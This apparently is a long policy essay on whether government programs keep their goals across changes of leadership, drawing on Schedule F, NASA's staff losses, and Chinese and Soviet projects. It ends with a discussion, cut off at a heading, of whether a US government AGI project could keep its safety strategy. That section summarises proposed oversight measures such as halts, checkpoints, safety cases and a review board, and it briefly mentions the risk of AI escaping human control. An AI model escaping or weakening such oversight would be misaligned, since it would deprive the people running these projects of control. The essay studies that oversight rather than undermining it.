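Protections that keep good programs alive can also preserve bad ones. Voters who elect a president to change a policy may find it still run by officials they cannot remove. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* argues that federal programs "too often persist without meaningful scrutiny." The group, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, supports a bill under which a bipartisan commission would review agencies and recommend keeping, reorganizing or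 closing them.

Lewis recounts that Harry Truman, as a senator in the late 1930s, wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways because transportation "should be no political football." But as president he found transportation policy incoherent, with authority scattered among agencies he could not control, and he came to support a single department under the president.

Defenders of insulation reply that Congress is elected too. According to Lewis, protected agencies tend to follow the moderates in Congress, and slowing policy change is one purpose of the separation of powers. Protection usually isn't permanent either, since a later Congress can remove it.

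The reply is convincing for rules that require officials to test a system and publish the results, since these help their successors notice a mistake, but weak for rules that require them to keep building a particular machine, since these make the mistake harder to correct. A law that locked in Reagan's original missile shield, for example, would have stayed in force after the Soviet threat ended. A protected testing office would have cost much less and remained useful under any strategy.

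Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of new weapons, and its director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. The law and the duties it assigns are still in place, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half, to 46 people.

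## Political appointees, career staff and Schedule F

A program can keep its legal mandate through a change of president and still lose many of the people who know how to run it, as the Pentagon's testing office did. New presidents replace the top layer of officials. Some senior career staff, the civil servants who normally stay, also leave after elections. Since June 2026 the administration has been able to fire about 8,000 career staff much more easily than before.

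### How a change of president reaches technical work

Political appointees fill about 4,000 federal posts, roughly 1,300 of which need Senate confirmation. Nearly all of these posts change hands when the presidency changes party. The total may be growing, because in July 2025 Donald Trump created another category of political posts, Schedule G, for people who work on policy.

Senate confirmation of political appointees took more than six months on average under Joe Biden, nearly three times as long as under Ronald Reagan, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies federal management. The legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell found that top agency posts were empty or held by acting officials for 15 to 25 percent of the time between 1977 and 2005. In September 2025 Senate Republicans changed the chamber's rules to allow many nominees to be confirmed in a single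 vote, which should shorten the gaps.

A typical appointee stays for two to three years, so about four are likely to supervise a ten-year project in turn, with acting officials in between. Some leave much sooner, as CAISI's head did in April 2026.

NASA had no confirmed administrator for most of 2025. According to GAO's *NASA: Assessments of Major Projects* (2026), this delayed the review at which NASA would set an official cost and schedule for the Moon-landing spacesuits. The review was due in October 2025, but NASA postponed it until a new administrator could look at the project, and it had still not set a new date when GAO examined the project. The delay may have avoided some waste, since the new administrator, Jared Isaacman, changed the Moon plan about two months after he arrived.

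### Appointees and career managers compared

The best-known comparison of political appointees and career staff is political scientist David Lewis's 2007 paper *Testing Pendleton's Premise*. It used scores from George W. Bush's budget office, which graded federal programs from 0 to 100. Half of the grade depended on results and the rest on a program's purpose, planning and management.

Programs under politically appointed bureau chiefs scored about five or six points lower than those under career managers, after Lewis controlled for differences among the programs. The appointees tended to have more education and management experience outside government. But career managers had spent longer in their bureaus and stayed longer in the job, and both were associated with higher scores.

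Bush's officials graded programs run by their own administration's appointees, so any favoritism should have raised those programs' scores. A bigger problem is that presidents choose where to put appointees and may send them to troubled programs. The grades also rewarded clear written goals, which experienced civil servants may be better at writing. In a later paper, Nick Gallo and Lewis found that programs run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees. Choosing appointees with relevant experience might therefore close some of the gap.

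Stronger evidence that staff turnover does harm comes from Brazil, where a new mayor can replace many municipal employees. Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco compared towns where the mayor's party had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won. Luck largely decides very close races, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Where a new party took over, schools had more new staff, and test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. In the same towns, schools outside the mayor's control showed no such drop. The effect is small, and running a school differs from running a laboratory, but the study's design rules out many other explanations.

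American civil servants have had much more protection, and most of them stay after an election. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found large partisan swings among appointees but none in the civil service as a whole.

Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and Lewis focused on senior career staff, using records from 1988 to 2011. Departures rose after presidential elections, especially at the start of a term and in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. The two findings are compatible because senior executives are a very small part of the workforce, though they are the people most likely to remember why a program adopted a particular rule or design. Neither study covers the much larger departures of 2025.

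### Schedule F from 2020 to 2026

Schedule F is a job category for career staff in policy roles that removes most of their protection against dismissal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 21, 2020 | Trump creates Schedule F by executive order |
| January 22, 2021 | Biden revokes it before any agency has moved staff into it |
| April 2024 | Biden's administration issues a rule letting career staff keep their protections if an agency moves them against their will |
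| January 20, 2025 | Trump restores the category, now called Schedule Policy/Career |
| March 9, 2026 | A new rule takes effect and replaces Biden's protections |
| June 3, 2026 | Trump orders about 8,000 positions into the category |

Biden's 2024 rule only delayed the return of Schedule F. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment policy, had to write a new regulation, and more than sixteen months passed between Trump's order and the first transfers. In a memo, OPM (2026) gave agencies only seven days to convert each employee.

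The administration moved just over 8,000 employees into Schedule Policy/Career (Bednar, *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026), far fewer than it had planned. OPM had estimated that the category could cover as many as 50,000 (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*, 2026). The employees moved are about 0.4 percent of the federal civilian workforce, but the change is large near the top of government. Added to the 4,000 political posts, they roughly triple the number of officials an administration can dismiss at will.

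It is hard to tell how many of the 8,000 work on technical programs. The administration has published little about which jobs it moved, according to *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* (Wagner, 2026). The total may rise. By August the State Department was looking for more positions to convert, according to *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026).

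### What a reclassified employee loses

An agency that wants to fire an ordinary career employee must normally give 30 days' written notice, explain its reasons and let the employee reply. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a body outside the agency. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that staff moved into this schedule can no longer appeal suspensions, demotions or firings to the board.

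Reclassified employees remain career staff and do not automatically leave with the president. Trump's 2025 order does not require them to support him personally, but they can be dismissed for failing to carry out his policies faithfully. OPM's final rule (2026) requires agencies to write internal policies against prohibited personnel practices, which include punishing whistleblowers. An internal policy is much weaker than an outside appeal, because the agency accused of retaliation also enforces the policy.

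The legal dispute is over the meaning of a phrase in federal employment law, which excludes jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from the usual protections. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress meant only political appointees, while the administration applies the phrase to career jobs as well.

No court had decided that question in the two main challenges by late 2026. The administration asked a judge in Washington to dismiss one case in August, and both sides had filed their arguments by mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump* shows that the other case, in Maryland, has moved even more slowly: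 the group asked in March to update its complaint and was still waiting for an answer in October. Neither set of challengers has won any relief, so the new category remains in force.

The administration has also claimed that Article II lets the president fire career staff whatever the law says. If the Supreme Court eventually accepted this claim, a president would have little need for Schedule F. Judge Jesse Furman rejected it in October, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, 2026). In December another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026).

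### Accountability or silence

Supporters argue that voters cannot change policy by electing a president if the staff who carry it out can resist. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* calls the power to remove such staff for misconduct or poor performance "essential to protecting democratic self-government." OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that the order was "very much about accountability," according to MeriTalk.

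Evidence supports part of this argument. GAO found in 2015 that removing a poor performer typically took six months to a year, and sometimes longer. Spenkuch and his coauthors found that the same federal contracting official's contracts had longer delays and ran over budget by about 8 percent more when the president belonged to the other party.

But the economists attributed this mainly to lower motivation rather than deliberate resistance. Making people easier to fire might frighten some into working harder, but it might also lower morale further. Many contract managers don't make policy, so the new category would not normally cover them.

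Critics expect experts to stop reporting bad news and fear a return to hiring and firing for political loyalty. The American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal employee union, said the order removed protection against political retaliation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Unions condemn Trump order making federal workers ‘at-will’ employees* (2026). Democracy Forward (2026), which represents the challengers in Maryland, argues in a court filing that presidents depend on career staff's expertise to carry out their own plans.

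It is hard to measure how often people withhold warnings, because nobody records the warnings they decide not to give. The clearest recent example of the risk of delivering bad news is Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, whom Trump fired in August 2025 hours after her agency published weak job figures. As a political appointee, she had no protection against dismissal, and reclassified career staff are now in nearly the same position. Seven affected employees asked to testify under pseudonyms in the Washington lawsuit, which suggests they fear retaliation, though they are also helping the side whose case depends on showing harm.

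A separate case lends some support to the worry about loyalty. OPM had asked job applicants to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would advance it. In September 2026 a judge blocked the question, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment, according to the union's own case list (AFGE), and OPM replaced it.

Job protection does not guarantee that people speak up. During Columbia's last flight in 2003, NASA engineer Rodney Rocha wrote but never sent an email objecting to managers' refusal to seek pictures of possible damage to the shuttle. He had civil service protection but was still reluctant to go over his superiors' heads.

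On balance, the evidence supports faster removal of people who do their jobs badly. It gives much less support to ending outside appeals, since a quicker appeal could serve the same purpose. The critics' concern matters most for staff who test systems, because their job includes telling superiors that something has failed.

### NASA's losses since 2025

NASA lost far more people through voluntary departures than it could have lost through Schedule F. In February 2025 the administration ordered agencies to shrink. NASA offered early retirement, payments of up to $25,000 for leaving, and a program that let employees resign but stay on paid leave for months. GAO found that more than 4,000 civil servants, about 22 percent, had left by January 2026.

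The White House was also proposing to cancel 19 of NASA's 36 major projects. Congress refused most of the cuts, but by then many of the people had gone. The losses at the three centers that manage most of the projects were uneven:

| Center | Workforce lost | Major projects managed | Projects the White House proposed to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard Space Flight Center, Maryland | 34 percent | 9 | 6 |
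| Marshall Space Flight Center, Alabama | 17 percent | 5 | 2 |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory, California | 10 percent | 9 | 6 |

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's layoffs do not count toward the 4,000, because its staff are not civil servants.

NASA's personnel office found gaps in aerospace, mechanical, electrical and computer engineering, and in information technology and cybersecurity. Of the 36 projects, 25 reported some effect from staff departures. In most cases the remaining staff took over the work of those who had left. Orion lost about 10 percent of its civil servants and had trouble filling several key positions, although officials said they had protected the Artemis II flight.

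DAVINCI, a planned mission to Venus, shows how a staff cut can create technical risk. The project lost leaders in management and engineering and could not replace them in 2025. To keep its schedule, it scaled back work meant to reduce risk, so the schedule alone would not have revealed the problem. Money from Congress let DAVINCI restore its staffing in 2026.

The cost and schedule figures do not yet show serious harm. Only two of the 18 projects in development reported new delays, totaling two months. Three reported overruns, totaling $501 million, but GAO traced these to other causes, such as late rocket parts. However, most of the data dates from January 2026, when the last employees were leaving, and NASA's personnel officials told GAO that the full effect had not yet appeared.

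Staff shortages could delay missions and raise their costs. Earlier shortages helped delay Psyche, a mission to a metal-rich asteroid, by a year and added about $132 million to its development cost. The problems also set back a Venus mission by at least three years.

In February 2026, Isaacman ordered NASA to rebuild its technical staff and bring some contractors' work back in-house. The next month NASA announced a program to hire specialists for two-year terms, with the option of making their jobs permanent. But the White House has again proposed a deep budget cut, so the agency is trying to recruit engineers without knowing whether it can keep them.

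## Whether one-party states sustain long programs better

NASA's staff cuts followed an election, as did many other reversals in American programs. Some people conclude that a state without competitive elections would sustain long programs better. Its leaders expect to stay in power, so they can set goals twenty years away, and no opposition party can take office and drop those goals.

Showing that one-party states sustain long programs better requires evidence of both persistence and quality. A program can continue until it delivers the promised results and still not have been worth continuing.

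One-party states can also hide their failures. The Soviet government did not admit until 1989 that it had tried to land people on the Moon. Lists of their abandoned programs are therefore probably less complete than lists of American ones.

### China's space station and railways

China's crewed space program is the best evidence that a one-party state can sustain a long program. The leadership under Jiang Zemin approved it in September 1992, with plans for a crewed capsule, then a small orbiting laboratory, then a large space station. Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping each inherited the program and kept its goals. The US presidency has changed hands six times since 1992.

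High-speed rail also continued under Hu and Xi. The table compares the main targets with the results. The first three dates come from Chinese accounts of the 1992 plan, and the station's date comes from a 2010 decision. The rail targets come from national plans of 2004 and 2016.

| Goal | Planned date | Date achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Test flight of the capsule without a crew | 1998, or 1999 at the latest | November 1999 |
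| First crewed flight | By 2002 | October 2003 |
| First docking in orbit | About 2007 | November 2011 |
| Completed space station | About 2020 | Late 2022 |
| 12,000 kilometers of high-speed railway | 2020 | 2014 |
| 45,000 kilometers of high-speed railway | About 2030 | 2023 |
| Crewed Moon landing | By 2030 | Still to come |

China's space program was often late. A rocket failure in 2017, for example, grounded the Long March 5 for more than two years and delayed the space station. But no Chinese leader changed the program's goal, as American presidents repeatedly did with NASA's.

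For the Moon landing, one Long March 10 rocket will launch a lander and another will launch a capsule with three astronauts. The two craft will dock in lunar orbit, and two of the astronauts will go down to the surface (Fan and Li, 2026, *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*). Engineers plan to fly each spacecraft without a crew first (David, 2026, *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030*).

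A crewed Chinese Moon landing by 2030 is plausible if nothing serious goes wrong, but the schedule is tight. In October 2025 officials planned to launch the first Long March 10 in 2026, according to ISS Tracker's *China targets 2026 for first Long March 10 launch* (2025). A single-stage version flew in February 2026, and a related commercial rocket reached orbit in July. But as of November 24 the Moon rocket had not yet made its verification flight, according to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026). Jatan.space's *Moon Monday #258* reports that the lunar version of the capsule may not fly until 2029.

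It is harder to show that one-party rule caused this persistence. The same party dropped an earlier crewed program, Shuguang, in 1972, during the Cultural Revolution. China's economy has grown more than tenfold since 1992, so its leaders have seldom had to choose between the space program and other priorities. Democracies have also sustained similar work. Every US president since Ronald Reagan has kept the space station, and Spain built Europe's longest high-speed rail network under governments of both its main parties.

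The railway's early lines, at least, were probably worth building. World Bank economists estimated in 2019 that the lines open by 2015 were earning the country an economic return of about 8 percent a year. Newer lines serve poorer, less populated regions, and the national railway company owes roughly 6 trillion yuan.

The network also expanded faster than officials could make it safe. In February 2011 the government removed the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, for corruption, and that July a collision near Wenzhou killed 40 people. The government responded to this obvious failure by cutting train speeds and slowing construction for a time.

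### The N1 and Buran

The Soviet Moon program was less steady than Apollo. Soviet leaders approved a landing only in August 1964, more than three years after John F. Kennedy announced the American goal, and they divided the work between rivals. Sergei Korolev's design bureau would build the N1 rocket for the landing, while Vladimir Chelomei's bureau, which employed Nikita Khrushchev's son, would send a crew around the Moon. Khrushchev lost power that October, and within about a year Chelomei had lost much of his project to Korolev.

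Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, had quarreled with Korolev over fuels and would not build engines for the N1, so Korolev turned to an aircraft-engine maker with little experience of rockets. Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy, Vasily Mishin, took over. To save time and money, engineers launched the N1 without ever firing its complete 30-engine first stage on the ground. All four launches between February 1969 and November 1972 failed.

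In May 1974 the government replaced Mishin with Glushko, who stopped work on the N1 although two improved rockets were nearly ready. Leonid Brezhnev had led the country for almost ten years by then, so a change of national leader does not explain the decision. Four failures and the American landing were good reasons to stop. But the party leadership had let the designers feud for more than a decade, and it then let Glushko, who was part of that feud, make the final decision.

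Buran, the Soviet space shuttle program, lasted 17 years although the shuttle never had much use. The government approved it in 1976, and it survived three changes of general secretary. Soviet officials wanted it largely because the United States was building a shuttle. Their analysts could not see how the American vehicle would pay for itself and suspected a military purpose. Buran flew once, without a crew, in November 1988, and Russia ended the program in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. An elected government might also have built it, but Soviet critics had no open budget hearings where they could question its purpose.

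### Chips and zero-COVID

China set up a national fund for its computer chip industry in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. It added a second fund in 2019 and a third, of 344 billion yuan, in May 2024. In 2022, the party's anti-corruption investigators detained the fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and several other executives connected with it.

A 2015 industrial plan called for China to make 40 percent of the chips it used by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. The research firm IC Insights put the share at 16.7 percent in 2021, including chips from foreign-owned factories in China. The fund still helped Chinese companies make more advanced chips than many outsiders expected. The government kept paying after it missed its target and arrested the managers, which is good evidence of persistence. Outsiders cannot tell how much the corruption cost because the government has not published a full account.

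China's zero-COVID policy, though not a technology program, shows how quickly a one-party state can drop an established policy. The government tried to stamp out every outbreak with mass testing and lockdowns, which kept deaths very low in 2020 and 2021. Xi defended the policy in October 2022 at the party congress that gave him a third term. Protests spread in late November, and the government dropped most of the rules on December 7.

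Officials had not prepared for this, and only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster shot. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023, *JAMA Network Open*) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the next two months. They used university obituaries and internet searches, so the margin of error is very wide. But the official count of about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks is almost certainly far too low.

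Australia and New Zealand had also tried to eliminate the virus. Both began to abandon that goal in the second half of 2021, more than a year before China, and reopened in stages after vaccinating most adults. China's leaders later reversed their policy within weeks, with no change of leader.

### Leaders who died in office

A few cases cannot show whether leaders generally matter more in autocracies. Comparing economic growth before and after a change of leader does not settle it either, because the economy affects who stays in power. As Benjamin Jones explains in *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, coups are less likely when growth is good, and US presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession.

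*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths should have little to do with the economy. According to Kellogg Insight's article of the same title, the data covered 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 65 died in office from natural causes and 12 in accidents.

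For the 57 deaths with enough economic data, the economists compared average growth in the five years before and after. In autocracies, growth changed by more than a country's usual ups and downs, while in democracies they found no clear effect. Across all countries, they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, a very large difference.

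The test detects changes in either direction, so it does not show whether autocrats help or hurt growth. In a December 2003 draft, Jones and Olken also reported that growth tends to improve substantially after an autocrat dies, but they left this out of the published abstract. China fits the draft's claim. Mao Zedong died in September 1976, and Deng Xiaoping began the market reforms a little over two years later.

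The finding for democracies is less secure because it rests on only 22 deaths, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The autocracies also include military rulers and monarchs, who may face fewer constraints than the head of a ruling party. Growth is only an indirect measure of whether a country finishes a rocket or a reactor.

Later research mostly supports the general result. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (2011), Timothy Besley, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol used a larger set of leaders' deaths and terminal illnesses, going back to 1875. They found that losing a highly educated leader hurt growth more than losing a less educated one, which suggests that a leader's qualities matter. Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira (2002) found that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, and that it also varies more from year to year within an autocracy.

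Some of that variation may not be real. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with satellite images of nighttime lights and concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. If a new ruler exaggerates more or less than the last one, reported growth will change even if actual growth does not. Growth over five years also depends heavily on luck, so even if leaders matter on average, it is hard to say which ones did well.

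### China's AI rules

China's AI policy has changed repeatedly since 2017, even though Xi Jinping has led the country throughout. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US research institution, divides the policy into four periods. The government regulated AI lightly from 2017 to early 2020, then cracked down on technology companies until late 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government relaxed its approach so that Chinese companies could catch up. The fourth period began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model nearly as capable as the best American ones.

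AI policy changed direction three times in eight years. Leadership of it also moved from the science ministry to the internet regulator, and the state planning agency later gained influence. Carnegie attributes the changes to leaders tightening control when they feel strong and loosening it when they feel vulnerable. This fits the first three periods, but since 2025 the economy has been weak while AI companies have done well, so it is no longer clear what the theory predicts.

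Policy can also change quickly for good reasons. In April 2023 China's internet regulator proposed that AI developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which is effectively impossible. Scholars published objections, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version in July was much softer. The government corrected a mistake in three months without an election, though the critics were experts and large companies whose help it needed.

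The plan for a general AI law has been less steady:

- In June 2023 the cabinet put a draft AI law on its yearly legislative plan, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023*. Some observers expected the law in 2024, as MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* recalls.
- The cabinet's 2025 plan, China's State Council's *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, lists 41 bills to submit or prepare, and none is an AI law. The legislature promised more research on the subject that March, according to MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025).
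- In May 2026 the cabinet called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).
- On November 3, 2026, a planning official repeated the promise. China still had no such law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day.

According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the legislature's plans still mentioned AI legislation in both 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared.

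Meanwhile the government kept adding narrower rules. It has required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025. A provision on AI in the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025). A regulation on AI companions followed in July and was softer overall than its draft but stricter about children, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

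China has not revoked its main AI rules in a day, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's AI order. But its most consistent concern has been political control of information, which matters directly to the party's hold on power. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of Carnegie noted that California requires companies to plan for an AI system that escapes human control, while China's rules put more weight on information control and data protection.

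China has recently given AI safety higher priority. Its policymakers have been preparing for some of the loss-of-control risks that American researchers warn about, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). At a meeting on June 29, 2026, China's cabinet called for better testing and certification systems. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation for controlling model releases. It is too early to know whether the policy will last.

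### Fewer changes, but larger ones

Programs in a one-party state face fewer transitions that could force a reversal. How much this helps depends on how likely a reversal is at each transition. A strategy that faces three independent transitions, each with a 30 percent risk of reversal, is about as likely to be reversed as one that faces a single transition with a 66 percent risk. These numbers are illustrative, but Jones and Olken's results suggest that a change of leader matters more in an autocracy.

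A leader who stays in power can also reverse a policy, as when China ended zero-COVID, and this adds to the risk. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that the Chinese state often waits to regulate until problems are highly visible and politically important. The resulting regulatory swings can be sharp enough to frighten investors. Officials who depend on their superiors for promotion also have little reason to report early that a favored project is failing.

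Democracies can also ignore warnings, as NASA's managers did before the Columbia accident. But critics of an American program can usually find an auditor, court, newspaper or opposition party willing to listen. This scrutiny does not always help a program survive. The same institutions helped end the Super Collider, and voters and coalition partners helped close Germany's reactors.

China may also have fewer orderly transitions in future. Jiang and Hu each handed over the party leadership after roughly a decade or more, and many senior officials stayed on to provide continuity. The space program continued smoothly through both planned handovers, but it has not yet been through an unplanned one. In 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, and Xi has named no successor.

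## Whether a government AGI project could keep its safety strategy

The United States will almost certainly have a new president in January 2029, because the Constitution bars Donald Trump from being elected again. A government AGI project that began in 2027 would therefore come under a new administration after about two years. No such project existed in late 2026, but several groups have proposed one.

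### The proposals

The best-known proposal for a government AGI project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defense procurement, which requires suppliers to fill the project's orders first. The recommendation includes no safety tests, stopping rules or oversight board. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch." Under such a law,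 a new president could change the contractors and the safety rules without asking Congress.

The Special Competitive Studies Project's January 2025 memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, proposed several AGI programs at once. One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, run by a general and overseen by the president's AI adviser. For the long term, the memo recommended a small team of strategists under the vice president. This is a questionable place for long-term planning because the vice president's term ends on the same day as the president's.

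In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) asked six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts how likely a government-led project is to build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. On average, participants gave a 34 percent chance, assuming such an AI is built in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop training the system and also acquires the finished model.

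| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Government leads a consortium of laboratories | 14 percent |
| Government hires a single private contractor | 9 percent |
| Government laboratory builds the system | 4 percent |
| Government nationalizes a company partway through | 4 percent |
| Government legally compels a company to build it | 3 percent |

These estimates are rough guesses by eleven people, whose average 90 percent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61 percent. But the two most likely forms would probably rely heavily on private employees, whom civil service law does not protect. Participants also gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, which would make outside scrutiny harder.

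*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed safety plan and takes no position on whether the government should start such a project. Under the plan, technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, each time computing power increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability listed as dangerous. Any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted immediately. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision.

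The board would also control four checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model received new permissions, such as access to other computer systems. At each one, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe.

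Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board binding authority. She suggests copying the appointment rules of two nuclear safety bodies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates their members, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three of the five seats on each. She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

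### The Genesis Mission

The closest existing program to a government AGI project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an executive order published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Administration officials compared its scale to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to AIP. Its goal, however, is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

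The order calls for a national research platform. According to LawAI, a group that studies AI law, the platform would connect federal supercomputers, scientific data, automated laboratories and AI models trained for science. The Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects by October 2026. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 awards worth $159 million, for work such as simulating a fusion device and designing enzymes.

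The Genesis Mission has a budget of about $5 billion, according to Washenko (2026) in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*. It also depends heavily on private companies. Eleven have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*.

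Genesis is not a government AGI project by Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still decide when to train their most capable models. Genesis would make such a project easier to start, since the Energy Department now has computing agreements with the leading companies, and more than a dozen agencies are taking part. But a later president could revoke the order behind Genesis.

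Trump has also considered partial government ownership of AI companies. In June 2026 he spoke of making them "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A minority stake would not normally let the government decide when a company starts or stops training.

### The argument that the strategy would be unstable

The case against a stable safety strategy has three premises and a conclusion:

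1. Safe development of AGI needs commitments that last longer than one presidential term.
2. New administrations tend to change the strategies they inherit.
3. Later officials can undo every available protection.
4. So a government AGI project's safety strategy would be unstable.

**AGI might arrive within one presidential term.** If it did, the president who wrote the rules could also carry them out. The economist Sebastien Laye wrote in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that the most optimistic analysts expected AGI in late 2027 or 2028. AI has advanced quickly enough since then that those dates are worth taking seriously.

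Even if AGI arrived early, the project would still need lasting commitments. Someone would have to decide what the system may do, who may use it and whether to build a stronger one. Hastings-Woodhouse's last checkpoint, on new permissions, could recur for years after training ended. A president who took office in 2029 would then inherit a working system instead of a plan, so dropping the rules could do more harm.

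A short timetable is also dangerous. NASA's 2024 Moon deadline led to rushed contracts, and an AGI project that had to finish before an election would have a similar reason to shorten its tests. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that if leaders justify a single project by the need to beat China, they may find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time. The first premise therefore still holds, but both the rules for building the system and control over the finished system have to last.

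**A strategic project might keep its support.** Presidents of both parties have kept Naval Reactors because submarines need it, and they might well keep an AGI project because they fear China would otherwise build AGI first. Congress closed or cut back most of the civilian energy projects after the price or shortage that justified them disappeared, but competition with China seems unlikely to end by 2029.

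But fear of China is a reason to keep building AGI, which doesn't require keeping the testing. Missile defense is probably a better guide than Naval Reactors, because steady funding didn't protect its goals or its testing. The Navy kept its methods partly because Hyman Rickover had spent 33 years building a technical culture, while an AGI project that started in 2027 would have had about two years to build one before a new president took office in 2029.

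The second premise is too strong if it means that most new presidents discard what they inherit. Joe Biden kept Artemis, and George W. Bush kept Bill Clinton's missile interceptors. In the most relevant case, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, but the government's testing body survived under the name CAISI. It is enough for the argument that each new administration brings a substantial risk of loosening the safety rules, especially if the other party wrote them. Trump's own changes of course on AI in 2026 show that the risk persists between elections.

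A protection can be useful even if later officials can undo it. Biden's rule on career staff delayed the return of Schedule F by more than a year. Whether such a delay helps depends on when the most dangerous decisions are made. A rule that took a year to repeal would cover all of them if they fell within a few months of 2029, but only a few if they were spread over a decade.

Foreign partners could make the rules harder to change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between AI companies and several democracies, arguing that a purely national project would concentrate power and could be misused against democracy. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also tentatively favors an international effort, despite worries about bureaucracy. But foreign partners did not save Gateway, NASA's planned lunar station. Partners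 would have more influence over an AGI project if they held some of its computers or could vote on each training run, as CERN's members vote on their laboratory's budget.

So the third premise is true but leaves out the time and political effort that repeal takes. The weakened premises show only that nobody in 2027 could guarantee the strategy's survival, not that it would probably collapse.

### Is stability worth having?

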